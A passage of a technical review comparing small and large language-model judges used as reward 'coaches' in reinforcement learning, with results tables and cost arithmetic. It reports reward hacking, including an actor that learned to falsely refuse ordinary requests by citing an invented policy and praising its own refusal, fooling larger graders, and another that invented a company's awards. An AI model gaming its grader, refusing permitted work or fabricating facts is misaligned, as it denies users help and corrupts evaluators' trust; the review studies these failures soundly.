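When coaches give their verdicts immediately, the actor trained by the 14-billion-parameter coach should beat the one trained by the 4-billion-parameter coach in about 72 per cent of comparisons. A trend fitted to all the runs gives a gain of 136 points for each doubling of the size of this kind of coach, and 176 for each doubling of the actor's size. Coaches that reasoned before giving a verdict didn't improve steadily with size. Every figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of 50 points may be chance.

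The highest rating in the study, 1645, went to an actor with 8 billion parameters whose coach had only 4 billion and gave immediate verdicts. A coach half the size of its actor can therefore be useful. But the researchers did not test that actor with any other size of coach, so a larger one might have done better.

These ratings may not reflect what people would think of the stories. The reference judge's verdicts matched the Reddit votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and nobody checked the judge's verdicts on the actors' stories against human opinion. When the 4-billion-parameter actor and a coach of the same size were at their best with immediate verdicts, 94 per cent of the actor's stories opened with the same line.

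### When the final grader is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for everyday requests. Their actors were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and their coaches were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, some much smaller than the actors. They trained the coaches to predict the 0-to-9 scores that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would give, and gpt-oss-120b also graded the results.

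Among coaches that scored without reasoning, actors trained with larger ones generally peaked higher and began exploiting their coach later. But all the actors eventually earned close to the maximum score from their coach while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. A larger coach delayed the decline, which agrees with Wang's finding in school mathematics, but no coach in this range prevented it.

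When coaches with 4 and 8 billion parameters reasoned before scoring, the actors' grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, especially after 700 to 1,000 training steps. This seemed to solve the problem, but Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama actor trained by the 4-billion-parameter coach and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Asked for 350 words on habits worth changing, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a marker suggesting the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy banning exactly that request.

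The researchers rewrote the grader's instructions to target this trick, but it still worked on gpt-oss-120b. It also worked on GPT-4.1 on the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 preferred the actor's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. A final grader much larger than the coach can therefore reward exploitation as if it were progress. This is a reason for caution about the story ratings and every other comparison in which a language model is the final grader.

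### Coaches that work from a list of criteria

A coach has less to decide if it is given a list of what a good answer contains. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B write criteria for each request by comparing a strong model's answer with the actor's. They wanted each criterion to contain the knowledge needed to apply it. For example, a coach might check whether an answer explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding, without having to know whether that explanation is correct.

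They then trained a 32-billion-parameter actor three times with the same criteria and a different coach each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results on difficult requests, creative writing and Chinese legal tasks.

| Coach | Difficult requests | Creative writing | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
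| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The smallest coach did about as well as the other two. The actor coached by Claude came last or joint last on all three tests, even though Claude was also the grader. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude rewarded longer responses during training, so more of that actor's answers hit the length limit.

The large coaches also made opposite kinds of mistake. On 100 human-labelled judgments, Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 answers and wrongly rejected 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted 1 and wrongly rejected 18. The difference is systematic, yet the actors turned out much the same.

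The experiment shows that a mid-sized coach can apply good criteria, but not that it could have written them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested smaller coaches on medical and scientific questions, again with a list of criteria for each question. They trained actors with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using either Qwen2.5-3B or OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B as the coach, and used gpt-oss-120B to grade the answers on four tests. They also varied how the coach responded. The table shows the larger coach's average lead over the smaller one, in points out of 100.

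| What the coach writes for each criterion | 1.5B actor | 1.7B actor |
|---|---|---|
| Comment, then true or false | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| Comment, then a score from 0 to 10 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| True or false, then comment | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The larger coach's lead was small, and it disappeared when the coach gave its verdict before its comment. This change mostly helped the small coach. The researchers suggest that when a weak model writes its comment first, a mistake in the comment can lead it to the wrong verdict. The grader belongs to the same family as the larger coach, which makes the small coach's good results more convincing.

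### When the right answer is not enough

A small coach may be inadequate even with a reference answer. In *RANGER*, Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to collect evidence from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things. The agent was a small neural network trained from scratch, and its three coaches were all far larger, with 8, 24 and 128 billion parameters. Each coach received the statement the agent was trying to support and gave a full, half or zero reward depending on how well the agent's path supported it.

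A separate model answered 150 questions using the facts the trained agents had found, and Mistral Medium 3 graded the answers. An ordinary search method scored 0.673. The agent with the 8-billion-parameter coach scored lower than that, the one with the 24-billion-parameter coach scored 0.697, and the one with the 128-billion-parameter coach scored only marginally higher than 0.697.

These differences are uncertain. The 24-billion-parameter coach's advantage over ordinary search is fewer than four questions, and a score on 150 questions has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. Mikhaylov and colleagues found a larger benefit when they combined the two search methods, which scored 0.810 together, but didn't repeat that test with the other coaches.

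During training, the smallest coach gave the highest scores and the largest gave the lowest, but their agents' final performance ranked in the opposite order. Raising every path's score equally would not have affected training, so the smallest coach must have been generous to the wrong paths. For example, a path might lead from the mathematician Ramanujan to a formula he is known for, and from there to G. H. Hardy, who studied it. That path reaches the right person but doesn't show that Hardy was Ramanujan's academic adviser.

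In Sun and colleagues' tests, a judge that had the correct answer could simply compare other answers with it. RANGER's coach also had the answer but still had to decide whether the evidence implied it, which the 8-billion-parameter model apparently couldn't do well enough.

### Agents that get feedback from their tools

The comparisons closest to MAPPA involve agents that act, see the result and act again. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter actor on household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping on a simulated website, and questions that require searching for documents.

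In their method, PROVER, the coach compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. The system then restores the situation just before those turns and just after them, and lets the actor finish the task eight times from each point. If the actor succeeds more often from the later point, the algorithm adds the difference in success rates to the advantage of the chosen turns. The coach's opinion is not used as a score. Zhang's survey uses this kind of rerun to define credit.

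The table gives the percentage of tasks each trained actor completed. The first row is GRPO with only the final result as reward.

| Who picks the turns | Household | Shopping | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| Random choice | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 94.8 | 46.2 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |
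| GPT-5.4 | 96.3 | 47.2 | 43.8 | 62.4 |

Every coach beat choosing turns at random on all three tasks, so picking the right turns matters. GPT-5.4-mini also beat the full GPT-5.4 on all three. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 chose too few turns. On search tasks it picked an average of 1.03, compared with 1.18 for GPT-5.4-mini. The environments scored the household and shopping tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini graded the search answers. Jung and colleagues tested each trained actor more than once but don't report repeating the training, so differences of a point or two between coaches may be chance.

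PROVER limits the damage a poor coach can do, since a badly chosen segment usually earns no bonus. But the reruns are noisy. If the actor had a 25 per cent chance of success from both points, the chosen segment would have made no difference, yet it would still appear helpful in about 39 per cent of cases.

The same experiments also allow a comparison between scoring individual actions and using only the final result, which Li and colleagues did not make. In CriticSearch, GPT-5.4-mini labelled each action good or bad after the fact, and these labels were added to the ordinary GRPO reward. The 4-billion-parameter actor averaged 62.3 per cent with the labels and 60.1 without them. The 2-billion-parameter actor averaged almost the same either way, at 54.3 and 54.1. Direct scores from a capable coach helped somewhat, but less than using the same coach to decide where to run a test.

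The choice of coach made a bigger difference on Android phones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, trained the 7-billion-parameter agent UI-TARS in AndroidWorld, where a program can check whether a task succeeded. During training, either that program or a language model rewarded whole attempts, but the program always graded the trained agent. Averaged over three training runs, the agent's success rate was 54.6 per cent when the program gave the rewards, 45.4 with GPT-5-mini, 42.6 with GPT-5.2 and 39.9 with a Qwen model.

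Again a smaller model was the best coach, as GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5.2, which is newer and presumably larger. But here the three coaches finished in the order of their accuracy on a test of 931 human-labelled attempts. With only three coaches, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The gap between the program and the best coach is stronger evidence that accuracy matters. A judge built on GPT-5-mini was right about 90.8 per cent of the test attempts, and its errors still lowered the agent's score by 9 points.

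### Why the most accurate coach may not be the best teacher

The phone experiment supports using a coach's accuracy on a fixed test set to predict how well it teaches, but several other experiments don't. A team therefore can't always rely on that accuracy to choose a coach without training any actors.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, coaches that reasoned first were more accurate than coaches of the same size that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched pairs, the coach that answered immediately trained the higher-rated actor. Across all eight pairs, the actors trained by these coaches were rated an average of 107 points higher. The researchers also saved a reasoning coach at several stages of its own training, and the version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better actor than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

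This may be partly because actors exploited the reasoning coaches more. In one run, the actor's rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from its own coach rose. Across the eight pairs, actors trained with reasoning coaches lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for actors trained with immediate coaches.

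The choice of reference judge may also have influenced the result, because that judge gave immediate verdicts and had learned to do so by the same method as the immediate coaches. When a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the best stories from two of the pairs, it preferred the immediate coach's actor in 42 of 80 cases, little better than chance. So the study shows that accuracy didn't predict the ratings, but it doesn't show which kind of coach produces better stories.

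Liu and colleagues found that coaches with similar accuracy can have very different effects on training. They measured how closely each coach's scores agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning coach that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored 85.9, and its actors kept earning higher grades, in Llama's case through false refusals. Another of the same size that had learned without this reasoning scored 85.1, and its actors showed the usual pattern of exploitation. A 14-billion-parameter coach that didn't reason but had a list of criteria scored highest, at 89.7, but its actors exploited it too.

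One explanation is that a test set counts every mistake equally and training doesn't. In DPO, let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one. A correct verdict contributes the loss −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong one −log σ(−βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The two gradients differ by

∇(wrong verdict) − ∇(correct verdict) = β · ∇Δ

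The damage from a wrong verdict thus depends on ∇Δ, which describes how the actor's parameters affect that pair. Two coaches with the same error rate can push the actor in quite different directions if they are wrong about different pairs. The pairs also change as the actor learns, while the test set stays the same.

A second explanation is that accuracy doesn't measure how finely a coach distinguishes between answers. When Zhang, Li and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B score criteria from 0 to 10 instead of marking them true or false, its judgments became less accurate in all four of their settings. The actors it coached nevertheless did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because fewer answers received the same total score. Razin and colleagues describe this effect of reward spread in their theorem. The same effect may explain why, in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based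 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter coach trained a better 4-billion-parameter actor than an 8-billion-parameter coach did.

Finally, the actor's attempts may limit what a better coach can do. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built two coaches on the same 27-billion-parameter model and used them to train a 1.7-billion-parameter actor in mathematics. One coach gave its ordinary next-token probabilities, and the other had an additional component trained to make decisions. When only one of the actor's eight attempts was right, the coach with the additional component ranked that attempt first 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.3 per cent for the ordinary coach.

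The actors finished at 76.8 and 75.5 per cent when graded against the correct answers, a difference of 1.3 points with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 3.1. In 57 per cent of the groups, all eight attempts were right or all eight were wrong, so neither coach had anything useful to rank. The better coach might provide a larger benefit if the actor trained on problems of more suitable difficulty.

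### Where size kept paying

The table leaves out Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, because both of their coaches were the same size.

| Experiment | Actor | Coaches | Final grader | Effect of a larger coach | Any coach smaller than the actor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, stories | 4B | 0.6B to 14B | 32B reference judge | Kept helping with immediate verdicts, uneven with reasoning | Yes |
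| Liu and colleagues, everyday requests | 4B, 7B, 8B | 1.7B to 14B | gpt-oss-120b | Higher peak and later exploitation, without reasoning | Yes |
| Mikhaylov and colleagues, knowledge graph | Small network | 8B, 24B, 128B | Mistral Medium 3 | Helped up to 24B | No |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, medicine and science | 1.5B, 1.7B | 3B, 20B | gpt-oss-120B | Small, and gone when the verdict came first | No |
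| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, requests with criteria | 32B | 32B, 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None visible | No |
| Jung and colleagues, agents | 4B | 9B, three GPT-5.4 models | Environment, or GPT-5.4-mini for search | No steady gain | None known |
| Wang and colleagues, phones | 7B | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, a Qwen model | Program | Followed accuracy, not size | None known |

The best explanation for the pattern is that size matters more when the coach has to supply more of the standard itself. A coach judging a story has to work out what makes that story good, so a larger model has more to contribute. In QUBRIC a strong model had already written the criteria, and in PROVER the environment determines whether the coach was right, so the coach had less to supply. RANGER lies between these cases. Its coach had the correct statement but had to work out whether the evidence supported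 it, and size helped until the coach could do this reliably.

Another possible explanation is the range of coach sizes tested. The story experiment stopped at 14 billion parameters, while QUBRIC's smallest coach had 32 billion and RANGER's gains levelled off after 24 billion. Perhaps coaches of about 30 billion parameters are good enough for most of these tasks, and the story ratings would have levelled off there too. The medical and scientific experiment is evidence against this, because its coaches had 3 and 20 billion parameters and size still made little difference once the coaches had a list of criteria.

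Training length could also matter. QUBRIC's actor trained for 60 steps and PROVER's for 100. The story runs lasted about 460 steps, and Liu and colleagues' runs lasted up to 1,200. If a larger coach mainly delays exploitation, its advantage will appear only in runs long enough for exploitation to begin.

Only two of these experiments use coaches smaller than their actors, and in both a language model graded the results. None of the seven experiments changes the size of a coach that, like MAPPA's, scores every action of a tool-using agent. PROVER's coaches only chose which turns to test, and the coaches in the phone experiment scored whole attempts.

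## Getting more from a weak coach, and what it costs

A team that can't afford a larger coach can change how it uses a small one. It can average several of the coach's scores, split the judgment into narrow questions, read the judgment from the coach's internal activations, or train the coach on whether its comments help the actor. Each method adds some cost, which the team has to compare with the cost of a better coach and of longer training.

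### Averaging several scores

The simplest method is to ask the coach more than once. Suppose each score has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two scores of the same action have a correlation of ρ. The errors of k scores then add up to a variance of ks² + k(k − 1)ρs². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of their average:

Var(average) = s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is s²/k. A weak coach with four times a strong coach's error variance can then match it with four scores. But at ρ = 0.3, the weak coach's variance can never fall below 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times the strong coach's, however many scores the team pays for. More generally, a coach with r times the strong coach's variance needs

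k = r(1 − ρ)/(1 − rρ)

scores to match it, and can do so only if ρ is below 1/r. In the table, r is 4 and the strong coach's variance is 1.

| Correlation of errors | Variance with 4 scores | Variance with 16 scores | Scores needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.63 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.38 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.13 | No number is enough |

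When one model scores the same action several times, part of its error varies between readings, and part stays the same because the model misinterprets the action in the same way each time. The correlation ρ is the share of the error variance that stays the same, and extra readings can't reduce that part of the error. If these fixed errors differ unpredictably from action to action, scoring more actions helps because they partly cancel. Neither extra readings nor more actions will remove a consistent bias, such as scoring long answers too high.

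If a coach gives yes-or-no verdicts, a team can ask it several times and take the majority vote. A coach that accepts 75 per cent of good actions and 35 per cent of bad ones has a J of 0.40. If its votes are independent, a majority of three raises J to 0.56, a majority of five to 0.66 and a majority of nine to 0.78. But voting makes consistent mistakes worse. An error convincing enough to pass a single reading 90 per cent of the time will pass a majority of five 99 per cent of the time.

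ρ is larger when the scores have more in common. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on different attempts at one problem. At that correlation, eight scores are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Repeated scores of a single attempt should correlate at least as strongly, since they share the attempt as well as the problem.

Judgments that the team obtains in different ways can have much more independent errors. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two kinds of verdict from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 4,518 decisions. The model wrote one kind, and a small classifier derived the other from the model's activations. The written verdicts were wrong in 40.9 per cent of cases, the classifier's in 15.7 per cent, and both in 7.9 per cent. Independent errors would have coincided in 6.4 per cent of cases,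 so the correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.08. Averaging the two verdicts probably wouldn't help much, though, because the written ones were wrong so much more often.

Combining models from different developers is more promising. Li and colleagues suggest using Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 together to reduce the coach's biases, but have not tested this. Lu and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept mistakes like their own, which supports the idea. One of the two large coaches in QUBRIC was also too lenient and the other too strict by a similar amount, so averaging their scores would have left almost no overall leniency. Combining models would not remove biases that they all share.

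### Splitting the judgment into narrow questions

A checklist replaces one broad question, such as how good a report is, with several that are easier to answer. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used checklists to train models to write long texts. Qwen3-235B wrote a checklist averaging 5.5 items for each of about 32,000 requests. Some items restated what the user had asked for, and others covered what a good answer would include even if the user hadn't asked for it. For a request to plan a home storage server, the items included whether the two smallest disks formed a mirrored pool for booting and whether the plan left room for expansion.

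A small Qwen3 coach rated each checklist item as fully, partly or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The average of these points made up half of the reward, and the other half came from a rule that compared the text's length with a target. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same actors with coaches that judged general quality without a checklist. The table gives the results on WritingBench, where a language model trained to grade writing scores the texts out of 100.

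| Actor | Before training | 4B coach, no checklist | 8B coach, no checklist | 4B coach, checklist | 8B coach, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.58 | 59.57 | 61.25 | 71.30 | 75.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.43 | 78.16 | 79.65 | 81.76 | 82.56 |

The small actor scored 71.30 when trained by the 4-billion-parameter coach with a checklist, ten points higher than when trained by the 8-billion-parameter coach without one. The larger actor improved by more than nine points with a coach of its own size and family. People also preferred its answers more often than those of the actor trained without checklists.

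The larger coach remained better even with a checklist. With the checklist, its lead grew from 1.7 to 4.4 points for the small actor and shrank from 1.5 to 0.8 for the larger actor. So a checklist doesn't always make the coach's size less important, although the results from QUBRIC and the medical and scientific experiment suggested that it does.

The length rule may account for some of the checklist's advantage. Chen and colleagues mention no such rule when they describe the coaches without checklists, and all their checklist runs include it. WritingBench also tests whether texts have the requested length. The rule is lenient, though. A text within 20 per cent of the target length gets full marks, and beyond that the length reward falls as e^(−0.5(δ − 0.2)), where δ is the relative deviation from the target. A text half as long as requested still gets 0.86.

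Checklists probably help for two reasons. Scores varied considerably more between attempts at the same request with a checklist, which gave GRPO more to compare. The averaging formula also applies, with k as the number of checklist items, and errors on five questions about different parts of a text are likely to be less correlated than errors on one question asked five times.

The method also uses the expensive model sparingly. The large model wrote one checklist per request, and the small coach assessed every attempt. Training ran for 200 steps, with 64 requests per step and 32 attempts at each request, so it needed at most 12,800 checklists but 409,600 assessments.

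A checklist can reward only what its author thought to include. In one published example, a trained actor had to introduce its company and list the honours the company had received. It invented a company and an endorsement by the UN Environment Programme. This text would satisfy a checklist item that requires a list of honours. Inventing them may be fine in an exercise but not in a factual report.

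### Reading the judgment from the model's activations

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. These can contain information that the model doesn't use when it writes a verdict. In the study of small judges, researchers gave a Qwen3 model a question, an answer and one criterion, and took the activations h at the last token. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability p that the answer meets the criterion:

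p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · h + c)))

Training the probe adjusts only the weights w and the constant c, not the language model. For comparison, the researchers also had the model write "yes" or "no", and separately measured the probability it assigned to each word. The table shows how well each method agreed with GPT-4o's labels on science questions, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't. A score of 1 is perfect agreement.

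| Model | Written verdict | Probabilities of yes and no | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

Even the smallest model's probe agreed with GPT-4o better than the largest model's written verdicts did. The probe also removed most of the leniency that makes weak coaches easy to exploit. Of all the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts, 33.7 per cent were false acceptances and 4.2 per cent were false rejections, compared with 6.7 and 9.0 per cent for its probe. For example, one question asked how stars release energy, and a criterion required the answer to explain that mass becomes energy. The answer said only that hydrogen fuses into helium. The model accepted it in its written verdict, but the probe rejected it.

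The researchers then used these judges as coaches for Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same training data and settings each time. GPT-4o graded the trained actors on 100 other questions.

| Coach | Actor's score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B, probe | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
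| 8B, probe | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe did at least as well as the 8-billion-parameter coach that wrote its verdicts, and the coach took 10.7 times as much judging time. The probe's lead of 0.049 is not reliable because the intervals overlap and each result comes from a single training run.

The comparison also gives the probe an advantage, because GPT-4o labelled the probe's training examples and also graded the actors. The probe had therefore learned the grader's standards, while the coach that wrote verdicts had not. A person who compared answers without knowing their source preferred the probe-trained actor's to the untrained actor's in 72 of 100 cases, but did not compare them with those of the actor trained on written verdicts. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, the probe-trained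 actor's accuracy rose from 33.5 to 38.8 per cent. So the training improved more than agreement with GPT-4o, though neither result shows that the probe is the better coach.

The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed best with GPT-4o's labels but produced the worst of the trained actors. In eight groups of four answers from late in training, it scored every answer above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group was only 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. One actor trained by the larger probe repeated fragments of chat formatting in an answer that GPT-4o scored zero, so exploitation of the probe may have contributed to the near-perfect scores.

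A probe is cheap to train. GPT-4o labelled 500 answers on 3,766 criteria for about $2.43, and the probe needed no further labels during the runs. A probe works only with models whose activations the team can read, which rules out most commercial services. It may also need new labels for a new subject. On medical questions, a probe trained on science scored 0.718, while one trained on medicine scored 0.782.

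### How comments differ from scores

A score can make a whole attempt more or less likely, but it can't indicate which words to change. Ye and colleagues give the example of a travel guide that calls Morocco, its food and its culture "amazing". A score of 5 would apply equally to every word. Their coach instead recommends varied descriptions and concrete sensory details. A copy of the actor that reads this advice should find another "amazing" less likely and a specific smell or sound more likely. Training brings the actor closer to the copy by minimising

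L = average over t of KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_copy(· | e, x, y_<t) )

where x is the request, y_<t is the answer before token t, and e is the coach's advice. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of token probabilities are. Each token therefore has its own training signal, and the coach has to express the advice generally enough to apply to other requests.

Comments also remain useful when most answers are good. If eight satisfactory answers all score 10, their advantages are zero, but the coach can still suggest different improvements to each. Ye and colleagues found that training on comments worked better than training on scores for new requests, although scores produced larger gains on the training requests. This suggests the actor trained on scores had partly learned what its coach rewarded on those particular requests.

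Training with comments poses a different problem when the coach is absent afterward. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a comment in between, taught the actor to use comments to improve its second attempt but hardly improved its first. They therefore train the actor to produce its improved second answer when it sees only the original request.

This requires a suitable baseline. Suppose the actor solves a problem in two of eight first attempts and, after comments, in all eight second attempts. If the baseline is the average reward of the second attempts, each of them has an advantage of zero, and the actor learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, which gives each corrected answer an advantage of 0.75. Even with a 95 per cent success rate on second attempts, all eight would be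 correct 66 per cent of the time, so zero advantages would be common with good comments if the second-attempt average were the baseline.

Youden's index and reward spread describe scores, so they can't measure the quality of comments. The natural test is to compare how well the actor does with and without a comment. A team can also use that result to train the coach.

### Training the coach on whether it helps

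Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, train actor and coach together with a method called Bi-NAC. The actor attempts a problem, the coach comments, and the actor tries again. Both models receive a reward of 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The coach's basic update is

Δφ = α · R(x, y₁) · ∇ log π_φ(z | x, y₀)

where φ stands for the coach's parameters, y₀ and y₁ are the two attempts, and z is the comment. The coach thus becomes more likely to write comments that precede correct answers, whether or not the comments read well. An additional term takes into account how the actor itself adapts to the comments.

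Singh and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B solved 36.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems after ordinary GRPO training, 39.6 per cent with fixed feedback and 46.6 per cent with a trained coach. But in their detailed results, the 39.6 per cent comes from a method whose feedback was a generic instruction to think carefully. The seven-point gain over that method therefore combines the effects of specific comments and of training the coach. The first-attempt figures below come from subtracting the reported improvement between attempts.

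| Coach | Actor trained? | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | No | 25.8 | 35.4 |
| Trained model | No | 29.2 | 38.0 |
| Generic instruction | Yes | 32.2 | 39.6 |
| Trained model, without the additional term | Yes | 32.2 | 41.8 |
| Trained model, full Bi-NAC | Yes | 35.2 | 46.6 |

Without a comment, the Bi-NAC actor solved 35.2 per cent of the problems, slightly fewer than the actor trained with GRPO. Bi-NAC's advantage depended on having the coach and a second attempt at test time, so it suits a system that will always include the coach, but not one that uses it only during training. Comments also did some harm. Under Bi-NAC, 21.2 per cent of answers changed from wrong to right, but 9.8 per cent changed from right to wrong.

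The results with an untrained actor are weak evidence about the value of training the coach. The actor improved by 8.8 points between attempts with the trained coach and 9.6 points with the untrained one. Its first-attempt scores also differed by 3.4 points between the two setups, even though the actor was the same. Results were better when both models were trained, and a single model playing both roles did as well as two separate ones, at 46.84 per cent. A coach can therefore be useful without being larger than its actor.

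*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* trains only the coach. The coach and the actor start as copies of the same Qwen3 model. The coach reads the actor's attempt and writes notes, and the actor tries the same task again with the notes in its prompt. The researchers sampled eight sets of notes per attempt and rewarded the coach when the actor succeeded. For comparison, they let the actor retry after rereading its own full attempt.

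| Task | Model | First attempt (%) | Rereads its attempt (%) | Untrained coach (%) | Trained coach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1.7B | 7.4 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 65.4 |
| Sokoban | 4B | 3.8 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 23.6 |
| Mathematics | 1.7B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics | 4B | 67.7 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

In FrozenLake, the actor has to cross a small grid without falling into holes, and the prompt leaves out some of the rules. Training the coach raised the success rate from 23.4 to 65.4 per cent. Before training, the coach's notes were less useful than the raw record of the attempt, so a team that compared coached attempts only with first attempts would have overrated the untrained coach.

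Much of the FrozenLake gain probably came from remembering the map. In a published example, the notes listed the positions of obstacles and a route to the goal, which would not help on another map. When the researchers rewarded notes for helping on other maps, the coach wrote general rules, which transferred much better. In mathematics, where the problem already contains all the necessary information, training the coach added only 1.0 to 4.2 points.

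The coach trained on mathematics also helped somewhat with games and with following instructions, so a team might train it on tasks with known answers and use it elsewhere. But it might help a different actor less. After the coach was trained, the actor assigned higher probability to its own guided answers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the notes suited that actor. The actor stayed frozen, so the experiment also doesn't show how much an actor would learn from training on these notes.

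### The bill for a training run

Li and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the cost of coaching. Their mathematics runs took 106 training steps and 8 to 12 hours on eight H100 processors, and each call to Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2 to 5 seconds. They estimate 3,000 to 10,000 calls per run and a total fee of $50 to $150.

The number of calls appears to be too low. Each step used 32 problems with two attempts at each, and each attempt needed three to nine calls. That makes

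106 × 32 × 2 × 3 = 20,352 calls at the low end

106 × 32 × 2 × 9 = 61,056 calls at the high end

or about six times the published range. The published figure would roughly fit a single attempt per problem with one to three calls.

The fee estimate fits the higher count better. With that count, each call would cost about $0.0025, which would pay for reading 25,000 tokens and writing 2,000 at the prices Li and colleagues list. With the lower count, each call would cost at least $0.015, enough to read about 190,000 tokens. Calls that large are implausible because Li and colleagues limited the agents' inputs to 24,576 tokens.

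If the calls ran one after another, 20,352 calls of 2 seconds each would take 11 hours, and 61,056 calls of 5 seconds each would take 85 hours. The whole run took at most 12 hours, so many of the calls must have run at the same time. With eight running at a time, they would take between 1.4 and 10.6 hours. Li and colleagues identify these calls as the main bottleneck, so running more of them at once might have saved more time than choosing a faster coach.

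Faster judging doesn't shorten training in proportion. In the probe study, the coach that wrote verdicts used 25.0 hours of judging time and the probe used 2.3, but the full training runs took 11.2 and 8.9 hours respectively. Much of the judging ran in parallel, and the actor's writing and updates took the same work with either coach.

The processors probably cost more than the coach. Running eight of them for 8 to 12 hours takes 64 to 96 processor-hours, which costs $192 to $288 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The coach costs $50 to $150.

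### When a cheaper coach costs more

Let C be the cost of running and training the actor with a strong coach, and let F_strong and F_weak be the two coaches' fees for the same number of attempts. If the weak coach needs m times as many attempts to reach the same result, it saves money only if

m < (C + F_strong)/(C + F_weak)

With $240 for processors and $100 for the coach, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with a free coach would save money only if training needed less than about 1.4 times as many attempts. In the earlier example of random scoring errors, a coach with a J of 0.40 needed about 2.5 times as many steps as one with 0.90 to reduce bad attempts from 50 to 10 per cent. At that rate, the free coach would raise the total cost from $340 to $600.

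The cheap coach saves more money when the alternative is a frontier model. For example, 40,000 assessments that each read 10,000 tokens and write 500 cost $4,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices and $50 at Claude Haiku 5.5's. The table shows how the limit on m changes with the cost of the actor.

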